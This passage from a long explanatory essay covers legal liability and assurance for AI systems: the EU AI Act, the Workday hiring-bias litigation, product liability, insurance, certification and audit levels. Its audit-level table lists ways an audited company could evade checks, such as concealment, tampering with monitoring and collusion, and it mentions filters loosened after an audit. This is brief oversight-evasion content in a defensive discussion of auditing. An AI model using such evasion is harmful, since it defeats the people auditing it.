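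Article 82 is a safeguard against gaps in the Act's requirements and in the standards. It would have no purpose if meeting the requirements guaranteed that a system was safe, so the drafters evidently expected some compliant systems to be unsafe. The European Commission reviews each order made under the article and decides whether it was justified, which gives companies some protection against an overzealous regulator.

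### Texas and Colorado: assessments as a defence

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives companies more protection than a legal presumption would. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but under the act a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem.

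If the case goes ahead, a company has a defence if it discovered the violation itself in one of several ways, such as through user feedback or testing, including red teaming. It can also rely on an internal review, provided the company substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to the *AI Risk Management Framework*, or with another recognised framework.

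Read literally, the defence protects a company that follows NIST only if the company also discovered the violation itself. Even thorough NIST documentation doesn't satisfy this part of the act if the attorney general finds the violation first. The defence also fits awkwardly with a ban on intentional discrimination, since a company that means to discriminate doesn't need an internal review to discover that it is doing so. It makes more sense for a large company where one team did something that management did not know about.

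The retailer might argue that AI Verify counts as another recognised framework, and a 2023 document from IMDA and NIST that maps their two frameworks onto each other would give that argument some support. Even if the argument succeeded, the defence would apply only to the Texas act. The woman whom the model held back could still sue under Title VII, and she wouldn't have to prove intent if she could show an unjustified disparate impact.

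Colorado's 2024 AI act, as originally passed, required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including disparate impact. A company that carried out the act's specific duties, such as impact assessments and notices, would have a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. A company that found and cured a violation would also have a defence if it otherwise followed the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Under pressure to rewrite the act, the legislature later postponed its start from February to June 2026. A company should check which text is in force before it designs an assessment around Colorado's defence.

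### Should an assessment earn a safe harbour?

Supporters of safe harbours argue that companies otherwise have a good reason not to test. New York offers some support for this, since an employer there that publishes a low impact ratio gives plaintiffs evidence, while one that never commissions an audit may face no consequences. DLA Piper suggests that employers have lawyers carry out a "privileged review" of their existing audits, which would help keep unfavourable findings out of court. A safe harbour could leave a company that looks for bias and fixes it better off than one that avoids looking. It also gives a small company a clearer idea of what it has to do than the word "reasonable" does.

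The main objection to a safe harbour is that it can reward companies for completing paperwork. NIST sets no limit on how biased a system may be, so a company can follow its framework conscientiously and still use a model with a large gap between groups. Employment law has already had this problem. Lauren Edelman and colleagues (2011) examined about 1,000 US federal court opinions on employment discrimination and found that judges had increasingly treated the existence of anti-discrimination policies and complaint procedures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. A statutory defence could encourage courts to treat AI assessments the same way. Companies could also look for the test that favours them. Gerchick and colleagues cite a concern about "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or model version that produces the most favourable results.

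A safe harbour also disadvantages the person who was harmed. If the model unlawfully rejected a woman, the retailer's careful testing doesn't give her the job or the wages she lost.

The strength of these objections depends on what a company must prove. Massachusetts's equal pay law is a more demanding model. An employer has a defence if it completed a good-faith review of its pay within the previous three years, before anyone sued, and can show reasonable progress towards eliminating the gaps it found. If the review was too limited in detail or scope, the employer loses the full defence but can still avoid the extra damages that would double the award.

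A hiring law could use the same approach. The retailer would have to test its model separately for each job, include the characteristic on which the applicant is suing, keep every result and show that it had narrowed any gap it could not justify. Legislators could also protect employers only from fines and extra damages. An employer that tested honestly would then avoid punishment but would still have to compensate the woman its model had wrongly rejected.

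## Who answers when an assessed system does harm?

If a woman claims compensation, the retailer may tell her that it did not build the ranking model, and the software firm may tell her that it never rejected anyone. Both can be true, because each company knows and controls only part of what happened. The regulator usually knows less than either company.

| | What it knows | What it usually can't see | What it can change |
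|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm (developer) | How it trained the model, which versions it tried, its own test results | Who applies to the retailer, how recruiters use the scores, who gets hired | The model, its instructions, the features it offers |
| Retailer (owner) | Its applicants, its shortlisting threshold, its recruiters' habits | The training data, the discarded versions, the reasons for a score | The threshold, the human checks, whether to use the model at all |
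| Regulator | Complaints, incident reports, documents it asks for | Most systems that nobody complains about | What companies must do next, through orders and fines |

Suppose the model scores people slightly lower after a career break, and many of them happen to fall just below the retailer's threshold. The firm could have found the lower scores, but it did not know what threshold the retailer had chosen, and the retailer could not see why the scores were lower.

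### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

Once the high-risk rules apply to hiring systems in December 2027, Article 16 of the AI Act will require the software firm to assess the model, sign the declaration of conformity, put its name and contact address on the product, and keep the logs the model generates if the firm controls them. If the firm has reason to think the model breaks the rules, it must correct, disable, withdraw or recall the model. It must also show that the model complies when a regulator makes a reasoned request.

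Article 26 gives the retailer duties that fit what an owner can do:

- use the model as the instructions describe
- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- make sure the input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as the retailer controls it
- monitor the model, and suspend its use and tell the developer and the regulator if it may present a risk
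- keep the logs under its control for at least six months

In the scanned CV example, the retailer probably breached Article 26 if the instructions warned that the model misreads scans and the retailer used it on scans anyway. If the firm knew about the problem and left it out of the instructions, the firm is the more obvious company to hold responsible. If neither company tested the model on scans, a regulator could investigate both.

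Under Article 25, an owner can also acquire the developer's duties:

| What the retailer does | Who has the developer's duties |
|---|---|
| Uses the model as instructed | The software firm |
| Moves the threshold within a range the firm planned for and assessed | The software firm |
| Puts its own brand on the model | The retailer, unless a contract allocates the duties differently |
| Retrains the model on its own hiring decisions, which the firm had not planned for, and so affects its compliance | The retailer |
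| Sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants | The retailer |

The retraining in the example is a "substantial modification", a change that the developer did not foresee in its original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Small adjustments do not necessarily count, but without the firm's test records, the retailer may struggle to tell whether it has affected compliance. After the switch, the original developer must generally cooperate and hand over the necessary information.

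The chatbot example is the easiest to repeat by accident. A store manager who builds a CV-ranking tool on a general chatbot has turned a system that was not high-risk into one that is. The chatbot's developer doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it has clearly ruled out such changes. The retailer would then have to document and assess a system whose training it knows almost nothing about.

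### What regulators can and can't do

Under the AI Act, regulators can examine a system's documentation and training data. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. They can also fine a company and order it to correct or withdraw the system. The maximum fine for breaching the duties in Articles 16 or 26 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower). A retailer with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million.

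Developers must report serious incidents, usually within 15 days of becoming aware of them. These include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination can qualify. But a retailer that never compares results across groups won't find discrimination to report. Rejected applicants seldom know enough to complain, which was also a problem with New York's reliance on complaints.

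Regulators can also withdraw their guidance. In 2023, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) issued guidance on how discrimination law applies to hiring algorithms. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts that the agency removed it from its website on 27 January 2025. Employers that had followed the guidance were still subject to the same statute, but no longer had the regulator's explanation of how it applied.

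Even a regulator that acts quickly doesn't compensate victims. Fines go to public funds, and the AI Act gives victims a right to complain but not to damages. To seek damages, they need equality law, data protection law or national liability law. In the United States, the leading case on AI hiring software concerns whether victims can bring claims against the developer.

### Mobley v. Workday: the 2024 ruling

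Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through recruitment software sold by the company Workday, and that employers rejected him every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another came from a company where he was already doing a similar job as a contractor. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

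US discrimination law applies mainly to employers, and Workday argued that it only supplied software. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The main federal statutes count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. She held that a company can be liable as an agent if an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants.

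At the hearing, the judge had tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly designs a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, then sells it to employers who don't know this. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination, so it seemed that nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be held liable as the employers' agent.

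Judge Lin also limited the rule. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the company that makes the spreadsheet software is not an agent, because its program plays no part in deciding whom to hire. The email service that delivers the rejections is not an agent either. Mobley had alleged that Workday's tools did play a part in hiring decisions, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

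She dismissed several of his other claims but let his disparate-impact claims go ahead. She found that Workday was not an employment agency, because it screened applicants instead of finding them. She also found that Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday intended to discriminate, since knowing about a disparity is not the same as intending it.

At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they make a plausible claim. Judge Lin drew an inference partly from Mobley's 100 rejections, their timing and his allegations about biased training data. The rejections alone would be weak proof at trial. The plaintiffs say that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate,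 Seek Class Action* (2026). If each application independently had that chance of an offer, about one in 13, roughly one person in 2,700 would get no offer from 100 applications. If the chance were 3%, about one person in 20 would get none. Among millions of applicants, many will have a record like Mobley's without any discrimination, so the plaintiffs need data that compares groups.

### The 2025 certification and the rulings of 2026

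In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people who applied through Workday from 24 September 2020 onwards and were "denied employment recommendations". She defined that phrase to mean that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received the result or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

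Workday replied that it doesn't recommend anyone. Judge Lin pointed to Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares an application with a job advertisement and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She thought a "low" label could amount to a denied recommendation, and left the two sides to discuss what should count as one.

Workday also argued that its customers could switch the AI features off or ignore them, and that applicants' qualifications varied too much for a joint case. Judge Lin answered that the central question, whether the system disadvantages people over 40, was the same for all of them. Applicants can ask for an order stopping the practice without showing that they would have got the job, though their qualifications could matter when they claim damages.

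Preliminary certification is easy to obtain, and it only leads to a notice inviting other applicants to join. By November 2026, just over 15,000 people had joined. Chang describes the collective as aggregating about 1.1 billion applications, but that was Workday's own figure for all the applications rejected through its platform in the period. Judge Lin called it a rough estimate that ignored the limits in her definition.

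On 6 March 2026 she ruled that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute. HR Dive (2026) notes that two federal appeals courts have held the opposite, so the same claim could fail in other parts of the country. She dismissed some claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, but let the plaintiffs amend them.

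They did so, and on 22 June Judge Lin allowed both to proceed. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains that under California law an agent is directly liable for its own conduct, so the claim against Workday need not depend on whether its customers are liable. The claim could also cover applicants who live outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from there. The plaintiffs also argued that Workday was liable as a direct employer because it used the same procedures to hire its own staff. Judge Lin struck out this new theory because she had not given them permission to add it.

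In late March, Workday asked for permission to appeal the age ruling immediately. Judge Lin refused in July because an appeal would not "materially advance the ultimate termination of the litigation", according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify class actions, in which applicants are included unless they opt out. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to split the existing age collective into individual claims. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone, and Workday denies that it did.

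### When lawyers own the bias tests

On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to give the plaintiffs the data from its software bias tests, because attorney-client privilege protected it. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, lists three representations by Workday that she relied on: its lawyers had selected the data, the tests were for legal advice, not business, and Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. Workday had publicised an "AI Fact Sheet" stating that it tests for bias, but disclosing that the tests existed did not waive the privilege.

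A company can therefore tell customers that it tests for bias and still withhold the results from people who say its software harmed them. For this reason, Maatman and colleagues at the law firm Duane Morris advise companies to have lawyers direct their tests.

An ordinary AI Verify report would probably not qualify for privilege. If the retailer makes it to reassure business partners, it has a commercial purpose, and privilege normally ends when a company shares a document with outsiders. Magistrate Judge Beeler's reasoning would also be hard to apply to tests that a company runs to satisfy a regulator. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts, which may take a narrower view.

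Secrecy can also weaken the company's own defence. California's regulations make the quality and results of bias testing relevant to an employer's defence, but US courts generally don't let a party rely on some privileged material while withholding the rest. The retailer therefore has to choose between disclosing a test and keeping it secret. It might try to do both by commissioning one test for publication and a more searching one for its lawyers, in which case readers of the published test would not know what the other had found.

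Privilege protects the lawyers' tests, but not the underlying facts. Someone with the applicants' data could run new tests, so the plaintiffs asked for the data too. Magistrate Judge Beeler refused this request as well, because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data from its customers on demand. CDF Labor Law (2026) quotes the contract, under which the customer "owns all right, title and interest" in its content. Some of the employers had meanwhile told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. The judge encouraged everyone to work together on a solution. She did order Workday to produce demographic reports on its own workforce, since it hires with the same tools.

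These gaps in the evidence now help Workday. In its November filings, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 people there is "no evidence" that its AI scored them. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it.

Workday also says that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a challenged feature and nearly 500 that did not. This is a fair reason not to treat a rejection as proof of bias, but it doesn't show that the features are neutral, since most applicants get rejected whatever software an employer uses. A useful comparison would measure whether the gap in outcomes between older and younger applicants is larger at the 112 employers, which again requires the missing ages.

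In *Meister* (2012), the EU Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to see the employer's file on the person who got the job. But a national court can count an employer's complete refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts that suggest discrimination.

### Can a software company be an agent?

Workday's strongest legal objections concern the word "agent", and Chang defends Judge Lin's reading of it in an essay in the *Stanford Law Review Online*. Chang starts with the fact that Congress did not define "agent" in Title VII. The Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992) that undefined terms of this kind keep their meaning in the common law, the rules judges have built up over time. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of those rules, one party must agree that another will act on its behalf and subject to its control,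 and the other party must consent.

Control is the main obstacle to treating Workday as an employer's agent. The employer can't inspect Workday's model or supervise it as it runs, so Workday looks more like an independent contractor. Chang replies that the right to control is enough, even if the employer seldom uses it. The employer can switch features off, audit the output, overrule a decision or end the contract.

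This reply would apply equally to a spreadsheet, whose buyer can also switch off features and cancel the licence. It also fits poorly with Judge Lin's reasoning, because she treated customers' lack of tight control as a reason to hold Workday liable, since suing only the customers would leave a gap. Both arguments rest mainly on delegation, and an appeals court that insists on real control could reject them.

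Workday also relies on *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that individual supervisors are not liable under Title VII. Judge Lin found Workday's situation different because Congress wanted to spare individuals and small businesses with limited resources, a concern that doesn't apply to a large software company.

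Chang convincingly answers a further objection, that the agency theory depended on the EEOC. Judge Lin based the theory on the text of the statutes and earlier cases, so it doesn't need the EEOC's support. This matters because the EEOC, which supported Mobley in 2024, has since withdrawn its guidance, and because the Supreme Court told judges in *Loper Bright* (2024) to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

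Chang would draw the boundary according to "decisional weight", meaning how far the software in fact decides who advances. A searchable candidate database has none, while software that rejects people before anyone reads their applications has a lot. If the software makes recommendations, its weight depends on whether recruiters judge candidates themselves or approve whatever it suggests.

The retailer's ranking model would fall on the side of this boundary that is worse for the software firm, since no recruiter reads the applications it holds back. The case of the CV-reading language model is less clear. If recruiters check each CV and overrule 80 of every 1,000 recommendations, they seem to be making the decisions themselves. If they overrule only 2, they probably aren't, though they might just agree with a good model.

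The test makes sense, but it ties the developer's liability to something the developer can't see. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. Workday could be an agent for some of them and not for others, or for one job and not another at the same company. It argues against a class action on the ground that a court could judge agency only job by job.

Chang also answers the complaint that liability would cripple the software industry, noting that recruiters and staffing agencies have faced liability for decades and survived. But a fault in a widely used model can affect thousands of employers in the same week, many more than one bad recruiter at a staffing agency handles.

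Finally, the agreement between Judge Lin, California's regulators and Mobley's lawyers is weaker evidence that the theory is sound than Chang suggests. The regulators finalised their definition of "agent" after Lin's ruling, and the lawyers are paid to argue for the theory. The definition still matters because, since October 2025, it has expressly covered those who perform an employer's functions through automated systems.

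Suing the developer doesn't release the owner from liability. Judge Lin repeated the Supreme Court's warning that employers can't avoid liability by delegating a discriminatory programme. A Connecticut law that took effect on 1 October 2026 also bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

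For physical injuries, EU law gives victims a more direct claim against the developer. The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss on their own, so the woman the ranking model held back can't use it. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive but withdrew it in 2025, which leaves her with equality law, data protection law and her country's ordinary rules.

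Suppose a hospital tool that summarises medical reports leaves out a large polyp. The doctor schedules the next examination for ten years later instead of three, and the patient develops cancer. The patient has to prove that they were injured, that the tool was defective, and that the defect caused the injury, but doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless.

A product is defective if it fails to provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider, among other things, how the developer presented the product, its foreseeable uses, its ability to keep learning after sale, and the relevant safety requirements. The directive doesn't set an acceptable error rate. The patient will argue that anyone is entitled to expect a summary to mention a large polyp, while the developer will argue that no summariser is perfect and that its instructions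 told doctors to check. A test with 1,000 clean results won't settle this, because it can't rule out rare failures and this patient's summary may have been one.

An injured person can seldom prove what went wrong inside a model, so the directive helps in several ways:

- If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets.
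- If the developer doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If the case is so technically complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

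The developer can rebut each presumption. Its assessment records could help it do so, but they could also contain the patient's best evidence, such as a test log showing that the tool left out polyps when reports were long.

Complying with regulations gives the developer only limited protection. It prevents the patient from using a breach of safety rules to trigger the presumption, and it counts as evidence of the safety people may expect. It is a complete defence only if a legal requirement itself caused the defect. A developer may also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Showing that its own tests missed the defect is not enough, and countries can restrict this defence.

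The developer also remains responsible for defects caused by updates it controls, or by its failure to provide updates needed for safety. An assessment of version 2.3 therefore gives it little protection against a claim about version 2.4. The hospital, as owner, falls outside the directive unless it substantially modifies the tool and then makes it available or puts it into service. The patient may still be able to sue the hospital for negligence.

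### Contracts and indemnities

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. Chang presents indemnities as the way for developers and owners to share the risk after the law has decided who is liable. This can work well if the company that pays in the end is the one that could have prevented the harm.

The contract's wording often limits how much an indemnity pays. Suppose a court orders the retailer to pay €2 million to rejected applicants. The software firm has promised to indemnify the retailer, but the contract caps the firm's liability at one year's fees, €60,000, so the retailer recovers 3% of its loss. Without a cap, it could still recover only what the firm and its insurers could pay, and a firm that had sold the same faulty model to 200 retailers might soon run out of money. A small buyer usually has to accept the software firm's standard terms, including any cap on liability.

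A contract binds only the companies that signed it, so the applicants can still sue whoever is liable to them. The Product Liability Directive also forbids contract terms that limit or exclude liability towards an injured person. The AI Act's rule on rebranding is a partial exception, since it lets the companies agree on who carries out the developer's duties.

US courts may refuse to enforce an indemnity for discrimination. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), a property company had built flats that were inaccessible to disabled people and wanted its architect to cover the cost. A federal appeals court refused to make the architect pay, despite a contract between them, because a company that could pass on the whole cost would have less reason to obey the law. That case concerned housing and disability law, so its effect on hiring software is uncertain. Without a contract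 the retailer would be worse off, since the Supreme Court held in 1981 that an employer liable under Title VII has no right to make others contribute. In *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*, SGR Law expects disputes over indemnities to follow from Mobley's case.

The more useful contract terms may be those that apply before anyone sues. The retailer can ask for test results by group, notice of each new version, access to scores so it can run its own bias tests, and a promise to preserve data. In Mobley's case, employers and Workday each hold part of the evidence, and a clause on who must produce it would have been easy to write.

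### Insurance

Claims by rejected applicants usually fall under employment practices insurance, while injury claims fall under general or product liability policies. Most of these policies don't mention AI. The retailer may therefore have cover without having asked for it, but may lose it at the next renewal.

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI risks. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at the time. WR Berkley's wording covered "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which could exclude a claim in which AI played only a minor part. Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers adopt, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. An exclusion limited to generative AI might apply to the retailer's language model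 but not to its older ranking model, although both can reject the same person.

Insurers worry most that many claims could arrive at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 retailers, each with a 1% chance per year of a €1 million claim. It expects to pay €10 million a year. If the claims are independent, its payments will exceed €20 million less than once in 500 years. If all 1,000 retailers use the same model and a single fault affects them all, the average cost is still €10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €1 billion in the other, a loss few insurers could survive.

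In 2025 other insurers, at Lloyd's of London, began to offer cover for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. A company called Armilla developed the cover and assesses each model first. If a chatbot that answered 95% of questions correctly at the start later falls to 85%, the policy may pay. This gives the assessment a direct financial use, but the policy insures against a decline from the measured level, and the buyer has accepted the original 5% error rate.

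Insurance can encourage care if the insurer charges less for a well-tested system, or discourage it if the price is the same for everyone. It can also give the company that writes an assessment more reason to make it accurate. If a retailer tells its insurer that it tested its model for age bias, when it tested only for gender bias, the insurer may refuse to pay when a 58-year-old applicant sues.

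## Would an outside audit or a certificate guarantee more?

An insurer or business partner may not want to rely on the retailer's own account of its testing, so suppose the retailer pays an outside firm to reassess the ranking model. The firm has less reason to overlook a bad result, because nobody there has a bonus that depends on the launch. If it has tested similar models for other employers, it can also tell the retailer whether a 4-point gap is unusual.

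An invented example shows how much that independence could matter. Of 1,000 hiring models, 200 have a gap above their owner's limit. Owners and outside auditors both pass 95% of the 800 sound models, but owners pass 60% of the faulty ones, while auditors pass 20%.

| Who assessed the models | Sound models that pass | Faulty models that pass | Share of passing models that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
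| The owner | 760 | 120 | 14% |
| An outside auditor | 760 | 40 | 5% |

Without any assessment, 20% of the models would be faulty. A pass from the auditor is much better evidence than a pass from the owner, but 5% of the models the auditor passes are still faulty.

If 1,000 tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, whether the retailer or an outside auditor runs them. The auditor also has to choose between conflicting fairness metrics, and it probably knows less than the retailer about who will apply next spring.

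### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The best-known certificate in this field covers the company rather than its products. ISO/IEC (2023) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains that the standard requires a company to assess its risks but leaves context, contracts or the law to define which risks are unacceptable. Two software firms could therefore hold the same certificate even if one tolerates a 3-point gap between men and women and the other a 10-point gap.

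Certifiers must follow their own rules, including ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO/IEC (2025) published to make their work more competent and consistent. India's accreditation board for certifiers reproduces many of these rules in a checklist, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). A certifier audits a company in two stages before issuing the certificate, returns in each of the next two years, and does a full recertification audit in the third. It may not also advise that company on managing AI. Its auditors must have worked in IT or data protection for at least four years, including at least one year with AI.

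The certifier has to determine whether the management system is effective, not just whether its documents exist, and the audit team must be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the system that failed. A company that records complaints but never acts on them should have trouble passing.

The rules reproduced by NABCB state that such an audit "is not a legal compliance audit", and the certificate must include a statement that it does not authorise product labelling. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that a certificate does not attest that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair.

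Suppose the software firm earns its certificate in January and in March releases a new version of the ranking model that has a 15-point gap. If the firm measured the gap, recorded it and had the right manager accept it, it may have followed its management system perfectly. The certifier might question that decision at its next visit, but the standard has no maximum gap.

AI auditing is also a young profession. During a transition period that can last until 2027, a person can qualify to lead these audits with experience of three information security audits instead of three AI audits.

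### Singapore's accredited testers

Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme covers the firms that test AI. Josephine Teo announced it on 18 May 2026. According to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), it aims to build up a supply of competent testers. In October IMDA named AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan as the first five accredited firms.

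According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the foundation checks the specific testing services a firm says it can provide against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit. It also looks at the firm's track record, finances and capacity to do the work. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. AsiaOne reports that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said accreditation doesn't mean a firm can test every type of AI system.

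The foundation never examines the systems these firms go on to test. Suppose the retailer hires one of the five to test its CV-reading language model. The accreditation gives the retailer reason to expect competent work, but the result depends on what the two companies agree to test. The AI Verify Foundation warns that the assessment does not cover later updates, differences in how a company deploys the system, or problems caused by connecting it to other firms' software. The buyer remains responsible for accepting the residual risk.

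The programme is for firms that test generative AI applications, so accreditation would be little evidence that a firm can test the retailer's older ranking model. A tester that follows the Starter Kit faithfully can also inherit its weaknesses, such as small numbers of prompts and no benchmark for bias in decisions.

Accreditation would make it easier to compare companies if all testers used the same methods. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed international standard for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which is partly meant to make results reproducible and comparable. Until testers adopt something like it, two accredited firms could test the same chatbot in different ways and report scores that aren't comparable.

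### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance by how thoroughly the auditor checks. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor mainly asks questions and checks whether the figures are plausible, then reports that it found nothing to suggest they are materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor tests the underlying records and gives an opinion that the figures are right in all material respects. Reasonable assurance means a high level of confidence, but not certainty.

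An auditor giving the retailer limited assurance might read the bias report and interview the people who wrote it. To give reasonable assurance, the auditor would have to recalculate the gap from the applicants' records and investigate how the retailer decided who was suitable.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, adapt this idea to companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

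| Level | Access and evidence | Errors it leaves open | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; the auditor queries several versions of a model from the outside and relies heavily on the company's statements | Undisclosed systems, practice that differs from the documents, abilities that are hard to bring out, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
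| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; partial access to the model's internals, plus logs, incident records and staff interviews; the auditor repeats some of the company's tests | Faults in areas the auditor didn't sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, training data and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
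| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by independent teams, with tamper-evident logs, hardware verification and unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the peak of existing practice and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged the two highest levels not yet feasible. Even for AAL-4, they write that "no verification regime provides absolute guarantees".

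The level refers to confidence in the auditor's conclusion, which may be unfavourable. An auditor could reach AAL-3 and be nearly certain that a company's safeguards are poor.

An auditor can also be right about the system it examined and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues give several ways this can happen. The company may run a riskier internal version of the model that the auditor never saw, or loosen a filter a week after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. The public product may be well protected while the model files are poorly protected, and a thief could run those files without any of the safeguards. In one real case, Anthropic's filters were missing on its contractors' platforms, and an auditor who tested only the public product would not have found this.

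Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI, so they may benefit if companies adopt the proposal. That is a reason to check their cost estimates and recommendations, but the proposal discloses more about what each audit would miss than most certificates do.

### The Carnegie Mellon prototype

Few people have tried out a complete method for outside assessment on real projects. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, describe one such attempt at Carnegie Mellon University. Their method has an outside assessor:

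1. identify the people behind a system and those it affects, from senior leaders to users and affected communities
2. interview them about every stage, from the original idea to monitoring after launch, and collect data, code and documents
3. grade each part of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for the process and its outcome
4. write a report with recommendations and one of four overall ratings, including one for inadequate access

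The researchers tried the method on two systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents, which a large private company had built but since withdrawn. They interviewed four of the company's staff. The second was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still being tested. They interviewed seven people involved with it.

The interviews uncovered problems that a technical test would miss. The company had built the tagging tool partly because its leaders wanted to show they were doing something with AI, though there was little evidence that the tool was feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, and one member of the team described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the model affected people after an allocation but had no way to find out.

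Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance then heard a 10-minute presentation of the method. They generally found it sound and thought professionals could use it. Three warned of possible errors, for example because assessors might differ in skill and judgement. One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment, since its internal team would know the system better.

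These results suggest that the method can find problems, but the evidence is thin. The researchers designed their grading scale using what they learned from the tagging tool and then graded the same tool with it, so they tested the finished method separately only on the housing system. They also did not collect either system's data, performance results or documentation, although assessing outcomes is half of the method's purpose. They did not measure whether two assessors would give the same system the same grade, or whether anyone's work improved afterwards.

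Kim and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call for long-term comparisons with teams that don't use the method. NIST and PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, helped fund the research.

The most practical lesson may be to start the assessment early. By the time of the interviews, people had left both projects, and others struggled to remember early decisions. An assessor who was there from the start might have persuaded the company to ask users whether they wanted the tagging tool before paying to build it.

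### Auditors inside the company

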